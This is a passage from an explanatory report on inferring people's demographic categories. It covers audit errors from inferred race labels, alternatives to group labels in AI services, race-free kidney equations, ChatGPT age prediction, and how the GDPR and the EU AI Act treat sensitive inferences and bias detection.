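But errors are often related to the outcome. For example, the classifier might wrongly flag people who write very short messages, and the assistant might give poor answers to short messages from anyone. If 60% of the 450 wrongly flagged users got useless answers, the failure rate among flagged users would be 47%. If the overall rate outside group X stayed at 20%, the rate among unflagged users would fall to 18%. The measured gap would then be about 29 points, even though the assistant treated group X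 the same as before.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when to expect each kind of distortion. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and no one in a low-income neighbourhood.

| | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70 people | 30 people | All |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 30 people | 70 people | None |

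The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only where people live would label everyone in the first neighbourhood A and everyone in the second B. The 30 approved members of B would then count as A, and the 30 rejected members of A would count as B, so the approval rates would appear to be 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

The audit can instead understate the gap in approval rates if the lender favours members of A over their neighbours in B. Members of A mislabelled as B then raise B's apparent approval rate, and members of B mislabelled as A lower A's. This is a serious weakness in a discrimination audit, because a method based on location can exaggerate differences between neighbourhoods while hiding unequal treatment of people on the same street.

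Instead of giving each person one label, Chen, Kallus and colleagues suggest counting everyone as a partial member of each group. The estimated approval rate for group *u* is then

*rate(u) = Σ P(u | area) × outcome ÷ Σ P(u | area)*

where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the example, each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%, because neighbours receive the same treatment whatever their group. If they did not, the estimate would be wrong again.

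The researchers tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that included self-reported race, inferring race only from the applicant's location. Giving each person one label exaggerated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while partial membership understated them. The single-label method also depended heavily on the confidence required to assign a label. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse.

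Xin and colleagues found that inferred race labels overstated one racial gap and understated another in the same dataset. They matched each North Carolina voter with the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. The matched premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was inferred. For Asian voters, the difference was $2.04 with self-reported race and $1.77 with inferred race.

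Mixing the groups together would by itself have reduced the measured difference for Black voters to $1.71. But the method tends to assign people the most common race in their neighbourhood, and insurance prices also depend on the neighbourhood. This raised the measured difference for Black voters by more than the mixing reduced it. Xin and colleagues conclude that an audit based on inferred race can help identify where to investigate but should not be the final measure of discrimination.

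Other comparisons with self-reported or observed race have found large errors. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* found that BISG's mistakes reduced measured racial disparities in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used demographic information that Uber customers had volunteered for research. The inferred labels substantially underestimated some disparities and overestimated others, according to the summary in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*.

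A larger sample will not remove these errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that the main problem with BISG is probably bias, not random variation, because the method relies on data from the whole census. An auditor with millions of records could therefore report a narrow margin of error around an inaccurate estimate.

### Whether uncertain labels can still make a system fairer

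Some developers want to use inferred labels to reduce disparities as well as measure them. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six methods for reducing them. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns and one adjusts the model's decisions afterwards. The fairness score was one group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other's, so a score of 1 means equal rates. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.8 as acceptable.

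One experiment used tweets to predict the party of 736 American politicians. The fairness score between women and men was 0.52 without correction. The researchers then inferred each politician's gender with three existing models, whose accuracy, averaged over women and men, was between 72% and 77%. The best correction raised the score to 0.73 with the inferred genders and to 0.94 with the actual ones. The party predictions remained about as accurate throughout.

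All six methods improved fairness on all three of the study's datasets when the inferred labels were 75% accurate, and the paper recommends that level as a minimum. When accuracy fell below 50%, most of the methods made the predictions less fair, because they were helping the wrong people.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish 75% as a safe standard. The study considered only categories with two groups. In the two datasets where it varied the accuracy, it changed people's labels at random, so the errors were not tied to income or neighbourhood as BISG's are. The study also used the true labels to check whether fairness had improved. A company with only inferred labels cannot make that check, so its audit could show an improvement that did not occur.

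The evidence on ranking is less favourable. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) studied systems that rank people, such as job applicants, while trying to represent each group fairly. It found that inferred demographic labels could make rankings unfair by distorting which groups appeared near the top, and advised against using such labels unless they were very accurate. A few wrong labels may matter more in a ranking because few people can be at the top.

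### Estimating a total and labelling a person

An error rate that is acceptable for estimating a total may be unacceptable for deciding how to treat someone. Lockhart and colleagues use the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in a reference dataset are women, a researcher can count each new Leslie as 0.77 of a woman and get a reasonable estimate of the number of women. If the researcher instead labels every Leslie a woman, 23% of the labels are wrong.

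Even the estimate is reliable only if the people being studied resemble the reference dataset. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. A tool based on the names of the whole association would probably underestimate the number of women in that section. Lockhart and colleagues therefore argue that researchers would have to repeat a survey like theirs in a particular setting to know the error rates there.

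Mistakes about individuals can also do harm that a total count of errors does not measure. Lockhart and colleagues cite research linking misgendering to poorer health, and a study in which people considered misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of inferring identity from names, has three transgender authors who expect the popular tools to be unable to interpret their names.

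The makers of the job-advice assistant could correct their audit without correcting any individual label. They might survey a representative sample of users and find that 66.7% of those flagged, and 1.2% of the rest, belong to group X. As long as the classifier's errors were unrelated to the quality of the answers, they could divide the measured gap of 13.1 points by the difference between those shares, 0.655, to recover the true gap of 20 points. But they still would not know which 450 of the 1,350 flagged users were outside the group. If they gave flagged users job advice meant for group X, those 450 people would get it by mistake, and 100 members of the group would not get it.

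## Deciding whether a feature needs group information

With a better classifier, fewer people would mistakenly get advice meant for group X, but the makers of the job-advice assistant still would not know whether belonging to group X is a good reason to change anyone's advice.

The argument against inferring people's social categories to adapt a service has four premises. A person's group is a poor guide to what they need, they did not choose to reveal it, acting on it can stereotype them even when the guess is right, and the label may later be put to another use. Andrus and Villeneuve describe most of these harms, though they were writing about labels that organisations collect to make their systems fairer. The harms are much the same whatever the purpose, and improving film recommendations is a weaker reason to risk them than detecting discrimination.

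### How much a group reveals about one person

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared ways of predicting how a person would judge hate speech, toxic messages, political questions and the like. They gave a language model the person's demographics, some earlier answers, or a short description of the person's values that another model had written from those answers. Earlier answers helped most, followed by the descriptions, while demographics generally added little. The exception was an American opinion survey whose demographic details included political affiliation, which predicted political opinions well.

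The link between demographics and opinions is weak even in ordinary survey data. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used age, gender, education, income and left-right politics to predict people's answers to 42 European survey questions. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, which means the five traits account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.21 squared).

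A wrong demographic label can also hurt a model's accuracy more than a correct one helps it. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) found that demographics did not detectably improve a model's predictions of where people would go next, even when the model had no record of their earlier movements. But when the researchers gave the model somebody else's demographics, its accuracy fell from 20.4% to 15.0%.

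*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) partly supports the view that some needs follow group lines. When two people judged whether a text was offensive, belonging to the same demographic group changed how often they agreed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Demographic information still improved predictions of how whole groups would respond. A company can use group averages to decide which languages or festivals its service should cover, and then let each user choose, without labelling anyone.

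Ignoring identity can also be unfair. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of hate speech detectors that ignore who is speaking, although a slur may mean something different when a member of the targeted group uses it. Under the first premise, a builder may therefore still use group information, but must show that a particular need corresponds to group membership closely enough to matter.

### Whether people mind the guess

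Inference lets a company define a person without that person's knowledge or agreement. Refusing to share details protects people only partly, because a system can still sort them by their resemblance to others who did share. Andrus and Villeneuve borrow the term "privacy dependencies" for this problem. People may also censor themselves. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status on it after they learned that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

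Many people are fairly relaxed about what a chatbot infers about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and were more curious than distressed. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

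Accurate inferences were not always useful or welcome. Participants rated 166 of the inferences accurate but considered 23 of those of little use to the system. One participant objected to an inference from legal records that related to gender identity, "especially in the current political climate". The study was small, its participants knew AI well, and the inferences ranged from hobbies to personality, so the high average is weak evidence of how people would feel if a chatbot guessed their religion.

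Defenders of inference also point out that a correct guess spares people a question. Whether this is worth it depends on how often the guess is wrong and how much a wrong guess bothers people. The job-advice classifier is wrong about a third of the users it flags. If a wrong guess bothers someone by an amount *w* and a question bothers them by *q*, guessing costs flagged users *w/3* on average and asking costs them *q*. Guessing is better only if

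*w < 3q*

or, in words, if a wrong guess is less than three times as annoying as a question. That may well be true of a suggested film. It is unlikely to be true of an assistant that addresses a woman as a man or assumes that somebody is Muslim.

### When a correct guess still stereotypes

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving language models correct demographic details. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and asked seven models 55 of its questions, with and without a profile of each respondent's age, education, occupation and similar details. With the profile, five of the models gave answers that were closer on average to the respondent's own.

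They then checked whether the models were making people look more typical of their group than they were. For each person, they measured how far the person's own answers lay from the centre of the group's answers, and how far the model's answers lay from the same centre:

*homogenisation rate = share of people for whom distance(model, group) < distance(person, group)*

The rate would be about 50% if the model's answers were replaced by those of another random member of the group. With GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI model at the time, it was 81%. The profile raised the average correlation with people's real answers only from 0.584 to 0.613. With one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the profile made the answers less accurate, but the rate was still 69%.

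A model that knows only a person's age and education can't do much better than predict what such people usually say. The usual answer is by definition near the centre, so some clustering there is unavoidable. This is a good reason not to call the prediction personal.

Some people want a service that fits their culture, and a model that avoided every group difference would serve them badly. But current models struggle to tell when a user would welcome one. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, the speech models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to adapt less when a user asked them to. Stating the speaker's demographics improved adaptation but also increased stereotyping. So a builder can't supply a demographic label and trust the model to use it only where the user would like. The user's request is a better guide, because someone who asks for a wedding menu from their grandmother's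 village has said what they want and why.

Correct labels may also narrow what people see. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) argues that a recommender that has correctly guessed someone's profile may then show them only what reinforces it. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that treating groups differently can make the differences between them look natural. Suppose an assistant shows care work mainly to women because women have clicked on it more often. The next year's data will again show women choosing care work, partly because the assistant offered them little else.

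### Later uses of a label

Organisations often find new uses for data they already hold. Andrus and Villeneuve describe PATTERN, a tool the American government developed in 2019 from prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the government directed the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic, a use its designers had not planned for.

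Users care about who else gets the information. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 if ChatGPT used an inference to improve its conversations, but at 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. A company can promise to keep a label from advertisers, and some companies will keep that promise, but users don't have to rely on the promise if the company never creates the label.

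### A procedure for deciding

These arguments do not justify a ban on every group label, but they do suggest an order in which to ask about one:

1. Name the decision that the label would change. If nobody can name one, drop the label.
2. Name the need behind that decision.
3. Look for a direct signal of the need, such as a setting, a request, an earlier choice or a measurement.
4. Keep the label only if no direct signal exists and a test shows that the label helps.

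The job-advice assistant has to decide which advice to give. To serve members of group X well, it may need to know more about the trades in which many of them work. The direct signal is the user's trade, which most users will mention when they ask for help finding a job. Improving the assistant's knowledge of those trades helps everyone who works in them, including people outside the group, and doesn't require labeling anyone by group.

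The test in the last step should compare the service with and without the label when every available direct signal is already in use:

*benefit = accuracy(signals + label) − accuracy(signals)*

A group label will look more useful than it is if the model it is compared against is weak. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied how to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Using a better general model, the same for everyone, improved the predictions by 1.11 percentage points. Adding personal information improved them by at most 0.13 points, and adding demographic information made them worse. The builder should also check the results for people who are atypical of their group, since Zhong and colleagues found that the average result can improve while the model makes most people look more typical than they are.

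### Substitutes for common labels

| Tempting label | What the feature needs to know | Direct signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Which language to reply in | The language of the message, or a setting |
| Religion | Which foods to leave out | The person's dietary choices |
| Race | How to expose a photograph | The brightness of the skin in the image |
| Gender | How to address someone | The title or pronouns the person chose |

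Ethnicity is a poor guide to language, because many people do not speak their grandparents' language. Even a guess about language background can offend. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that a model's profile of a researcher, generated from their papers, included a comment about awkward phrasing and a "potential non-native English writing background". If the researcher wants help with phrasing, the assistant can offer to edit the text without guessing their language background.

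A dietary setting works for a Muslim who eats pork, a Hindu who eats beef and an atheist who eats neither. But a record that someone eats only kosher food is a proxy for religion, and an advertiser could misuse it much as it could misuse a religious label. The recipe feature should therefore not share the setting, and if the person only needs to avoid pork, storing "no pork" is safer than storing "halal".

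A camera needs a measurement of how much light a face reflects. This amount varies widely among people of the same race and changes with the lighting, so the camera should measure it in each image and doesn't need to store the result. Its developers still have to test it on people with a wide range of skin tones.

In English, an assistant can usually avoid gender by addressing the user as "you". This is harder in Polish, where past-tense verbs show the gender of the person addressed, but the assistant can rephrase the sentence or ask which form the person prefers. If it inferred gender instead, it would be wrong most often for the people to whom the right form matters most, as the tests of name-based tools showed.

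### Removing race from kidney estimates

Medicine has replaced a group label in estimating how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors base this estimate partly on the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For years, the standard equations gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same test result. Suppose patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20, and the adjustment for race adds 15%. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 19 scores about 22 and has to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

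*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the move away from using race in the equation that estimates kidney function. Two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force in 2020, and in 2021 it recommended that doctors stop using race in the equation. From July 2022, American transplant programmes had to use a race-free version.

The programmes also had to restore lost waiting time. More than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years, according to Mass General Brigham. Its researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Transplants were becoming more common overall during the same period, so the policy may not account for the whole increase.

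To make this correction, programmes had to identify the Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains. That would have been difficult without a record of race. An organisation that has harmed people by using a label may therefore need to keep the label until it has repaired the harm.

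Removing race may also harm some patients. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation of drug doses for 340 Black patients. Taking the race term out of the older equation raised the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. If the resulting lower estimate of kidney function is wrong, such a patient may get too little chemotherapy. However, the simulation only deleted the race term, whereas the whole equation was recalculated for the 2021 version. Among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, using the 2021 version changed few diagnoses overall and modestly increased kidney disease diagnoses in people of African ancestry, according to *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*.

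A better measurement may avoid much of this dispute. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that race-free creatinine equations still have some bias, but that the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, was not associated with race. Doctors who use cystatin C have a more direct signal of kidney function and don't need to decide who counts as Black.

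### Age as the hard case

Age is harder to replace. A child may need protection without asking for it, and may well lie about their age to avoid it. This is why child-protection rules push services to estimate age. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* presents ways to suppress a model's response to age cues, but warns that doing so could remove useful protection from children along with the stereotypes.

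OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language or implied feelings, for every user it could identify as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can put a user in the teen version even if they gave an adult date of birth at sign-up.

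If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, they get an email and can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image or document, and then stops predicting that user's age. Users can also object by email. They can see their age category in the settings but can't edit it there.

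In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ChatGPT's age prediction system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. The system also misclassifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. YouTube's earlier age prediction had also wrongly flagged many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

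OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults. Imagine a service with 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults that misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 880 minors and 450 adults, so about a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. Those adults would have to accept the restrictions or show their face or passport to a stranger. Inferring age was supposed to save people from having to prove it, but it leads to the collection of more sensitive data.

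These drawbacks are easier to accept if the teen version works. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reported that some protections worked but others failed. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. It also sent no alert during other, hour-long conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. More accurate age prediction would not have helped, because the tester had posed as a child from the start.

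The procedure leads to different results for different protections. Sexual roleplay justifies an age check, because the service should refuse it to a 15-year-old who writes like an adult. Someone who says they want to die needs a careful response at any age, so the service can act on the message itself. To alert a parent, the service must know that the user is a child, but a parent who has linked the account can confirm this. When a service does need an age label, "under 18" or "18 or over" is usually enough and reveals less than a date of birth.

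### Whether memory and profile controls work

A chatbot should keep notes about a user's identity in its memory only if the user has asked for them. This would change current practice, since Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested very few of ChatGPT's notes. A note such as "Wants prices in rupees" is more useful to a shopping assistant than "Indian woman in her thirties", and the user is less likely to resent it.

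Some evidence suggests that the form of the information matters. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the demographic profile with a conversation, the average homogenisation rate across the seven models fell from 66% to 44%. Most of these conversations were artificial, but answers also moved away from the group's centre in three of four models with 80 real ones. The answers were usually slightly less accurate than with a profile. In a preliminary test on GPT-5.1, adding memory-style notes about a person's values to the profile raised the rate from 81% to 93%, though the notes came from survey data that already correlated with demographics.

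Storing whole conversations instead of group labels only partly solves the problem, because a model can infer much of the same information from a long history. Storing a few specific preferences is safer than storing either.

Users should be able to see and edit whatever the system keeps. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct wrong inferences and to restrict who could use some of the correct ones. Edits can change a model's predictions in ways that make sense, as Sorensen and colleagues found when they reworded a value description. But deleting a note does not stop a model from making the same hidden inference in the next conversation.

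Telling a model not to make assumptions is the easiest control to apply, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tested three small models by asking for film recommendations after conversations containing cues to race, gender or age. An instruction to ignore demographics had little effect, and with Mistral-7B it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the relevant direction from the model's activations worked better, by a factor of up to 9.2 on Qwen3-8B. But it significantly reduced stereotyped recommendations in only seven of 18 settings, and it left the response to the other cue unchanged in only three of those seven.

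Larger models may follow such an instruction more closely. Before relying on the instruction, a builder can run the same paired prompts with and without it to see whether it reduces the difference between the answers.

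## Checking European law

Even if the makers of the job-advice assistant find a good reason to record who belongs to group X, they may have no legal right to do it in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is. It regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using, sharing and even erasing information about an identifiable person.

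### What Article 9 bans

Article 9 of the GDPR starts by banning the processing of personal data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data processed to identify someone. Lawyers call all of this special category data.

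Gender and age are not on the list, and disability is covered mainly as health data. A company may record a user's gender if it follows the GDPR's ordinary rules, including data minimisation. In *Mousse*, a January 2025 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice found that a French seller of train tickets did not need to make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to sell them a ticket.

Article 9 has ten exceptions. One applies when a person gives explicit consent for a purpose the company has specified. Another allows processing that is necessary for reasons of "substantial public interest", but only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned. A company therefore can't rely on this exception just because it thinks its fairness audit is worthwhile.

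### How inferences came under the ban

A reader can often infer someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of this online. In August 2022, the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in Case C-184/20 that publishing such names counted as processing special category data.

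The judges held that Article 9 applies if someone could learn the sensitive fact from the data by comparison or deduction. The article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or religion but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to call for a more direct link. The judges rejected that distinction because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others.

The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) extended this reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold over-the-counter medicines on Amazon, and a rival sued him for handling customers' health data without their consent. Customers might have been buying for somebody else, so Advocate General Szpunar, one of the court's legal advisers, had proposed counting the data as health data only if it revealed something about the customer's health with some degree of certainty, according to Härting's *The handling of sensitive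 data in online shops*. The judges did not adopt this test and held that a customer's name, address and order were health data even if the medicine was only probably for the customer.

They also repeated a principle from a 2023 case involving Meta, that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. They allowed national laws to let competitors sue over GDPR breaches, so a company may face a lawsuit even if none of its users complains.

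In December 2025 the court went further and required online marketplaces to identify adverts containing sensitive data before they appear, according to *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). If the advertiser is not the person described, the marketplace must refuse the advert unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The case concerned an advert that implied something about a woman's sex life, and EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the claim was sensitive data whether or not it was true. To comply, a marketplace will probably have to scan everybody's adverts for signs of religion, health or sexuality, which is itself a kind of inference.

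In the CJEU's latest ruling, *Case C-474/24* (2026), four Austrian athletes objected to having their doping bans published online. The court kept the deduction test but held that a doping ban is not, in principle, health data. Even naming the banned substance generally does not reveal anything about an athlete's health, though it may when combined with other information, as with a drug taken for a particular medical condition.

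### What the rulings leave open

Article 9 probably covers wrong guesses. If a company's records describe someone as Muslim, the 2024 ruling suggests that the company can't escape the ban by showing that the person is Christian. It is less clear how weak a guess can be and still be covered. In the invented example of cues in users' messages, one turn of phrase raised the chance that a user belonged to group X only from 10% to 25%. The court hasn't named a percentage. It has accepted a probable link between a customer and a medicine, and generally rejected one between a doping substance and an athlete's health. If 25% were enough, very few messages would fall outside Article 9.

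Unintended inferences raise the same problem. Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* points out that the pharmacy ruling seems to cover a shop that sells halal food or religious clothing, if a customer's beliefs could be inferred from the order. British guidance gives more weight to the company's intent. A company in the EU can't safely rely on that guidance. But if every grocery order were special category data, supermarkets would need explicit consent or another exception to deliver food.

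None of these rulings dealt with a category that a model encodes but never writes down. Reading the category with a probe is arguably the kind of deduction the court has in mind. But a chatbot's activations may exist only while it composes a reply, nobody normally reads them, and probes trained on real conversations have not been very accurate. The argument is stronger for X's recommender, which represents each user as a list of numbers that tracks their politics. A builder who stores such lists should check what can be read from them before assuming that Article 9 does not apply.

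Official guidance may settle some of this. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in mid-2026 that the European Commission and the data protection authorities were drafting joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI law, including for bias detection, and might adopt them by the end of the year. The authorities have also written guidelines on collecting web pages to train generative AI, which, according to Europrivacy, set out when developers may process special category data found on those pages.

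### Solove's objection to the whole distinction

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that better guidance can't preserve the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data. His main example is a 2012 New York Times story about the American retailer Target, which worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. No legislator would list such purchases as sensitive data. Solove also cites a review of 327 studies that inferred characteristics including race, religion, health and sexual orientation.

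Lawmakers then have two bad options. If the law does not treat inferences as sensitive data, a company can avoid the rules by guessing what it is not allowed to ask. If the law does, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive, and the rules would be almost impossible to follow. Solove thinks inference also makes consent meaningless. Target's customers knew they were giving the shop a record of the soap they bought, but not that the shop could use it to infer a pregnancy.

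The CJEU has chosen to count inferences when deciding which data is sensitive, and the doping case looks like an attempt to keep that category from covering all data. Solove may overstate how easily models make these inferences. He cites a 95% success rate at identifying race from Facebook likes, which measures how often a model could tell which user was Black and which was white when given one of each. Finding the members of a small group in a large population is much harder. Language models have also done poorly at inferring ethnicity from a single conversation.

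His argument is strongest for services that keep long histories, but some GDPR rules don't depend on the distinction. Data minimisation, for example, applies to cotton ball purchases as much as to medical records, so a company that deletes old purchase data reduces the problem however the courts classify that data.

### Sorting people by face or voice

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the person consents. Biometric data here means data derived by technical processing from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking.

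The list in Article 5(1)(g) does not include gender, age, health or disability. It also includes race but not ethnic origin, although the GDPR names both, so it is arguable whether the list covers a system that claims to detect ethnicity. Software that infers the omitted characteristics from a face may still count as "high-risk" under the AI Act and so have to meet stricter requirements.

Some uses also fall outside the ban. Developers may label or filter lawfully obtained biometric data, for example to check whether a photo collection contains enough dark-skinned faces. The ban has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. It also doesn't apply to minor features that another commercial service strictly needs for technical reasons, because the Act doesn't define these as biometric categorisation.

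The ban would not stop the job-advice assistant from guessing a user's religion from typed messages, since ordinary text is not biometric data. If the makers added a voice version that guessed users' race from how they sounded, the ban would apply. The GDPR covers both versions.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Until 2026, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process special category data to look for bias. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses one. Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, replaces the old rule and extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

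The processing has to be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, and all six of these conditions apply:

| Condition | What it would mean for the job-advice assistant |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | Try invented conversations first |
| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace users' names with codes and keep the labels away from the live system |
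| Strict control and documentation of access | Authorise a few named staff and log each time they open the file |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the test in-house |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date before collecting anything |
| A record of why sensitive data was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write down what the invented conversations failed to show |

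The condition on other parties could complicate outside audits, which are often the most credible. The GDPR distinguishes a contractor who handles data on a company's instructions from a "third party", but Article 4a refers to "other parties", and it is unclear whether that includes contractors. Until a court or regulator clarifies this, an outside auditor might design the test and check the totals without seeing the labels. There are also ways to compare groups that expose less about individuals.

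For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a covers only biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It also states that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 4a therefore does not require a company to check whether its chatbot works worse for one ethnic group. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but the law that introduced Article 4a also postponed the obligations for those systems.

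### Whether the assistant could use Article 4a

The job-advice assistant is probably not high-risk, because it advises people looking for work and does not choose between applicants. It would become high-risk if an employer used it to rank applications. EU law already forbids racial discrimination in access to vocational guidance, so if group X is an ethnic group, useless answers for 40% of the group and 20% of everyone else look serious enough to investigate.

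The makers have to ask whether synthetic data would be enough. It would be enough for a paired-prompt test of whether the assistant reacts to group X's way of writing. But the other possible cause was that the assistant knows too little about the trades many members work in. Invented conversations would reveal this only if the makers already knew which trades to include and what people in them ask. Invented conversations also can't show how often real members of the group get a useless answer.

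If the makers do need real labels, they do not need 10,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 100 members of group X and 900 others. The usual margin of error for the gap between two failure rates is

*1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.10*

or about 10 percentage points. The test would typically find a gap of between 10 and 30 points, which is enough to establish that there is a problem. It would be hard to argue that the other 9,000 labels were strictly necessary.

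Article 4a does not distinguish between stated and inferred labels. However, a classifier that is wrong about a third of the people it flags is a poor tool for a test that has to be strictly necessary, and the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Asking the 1,000 users would give better labels. If the users freely gave explicit consent, the makers could also rely on the consent exception in Article 9 of the GDPR and would not need Article 4a.

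Suppose the assistant's makers use Article 4a and plan to keep the labels for six months. If a new version of the assistant lowers the failure rate for group X to 20% after four months, they must delete the labels then. If the gap remains after six months, they must still delete the labels and would need to justify collecting new ones. They can keep the totals, because "40 of 100" does not identify anyone in a group of that size. The hardest case is a bias that returns with a later update, because the makers will already have deleted the labels they would need to detect it.

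The deletion rule may also make it harder to remedy past harm, as American transplant programmes did using race records. Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias in an AI system, but it is doubtful whether that includes finding and compensating people the system has already harmed.

### Reasons and objections

The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. This links Article 4a to the exception in Article 9. The introduction says the permission should be extended because harmful bias also arises in systems outside the high-risk list and from the way deployers use a system. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut some groups out of public services.

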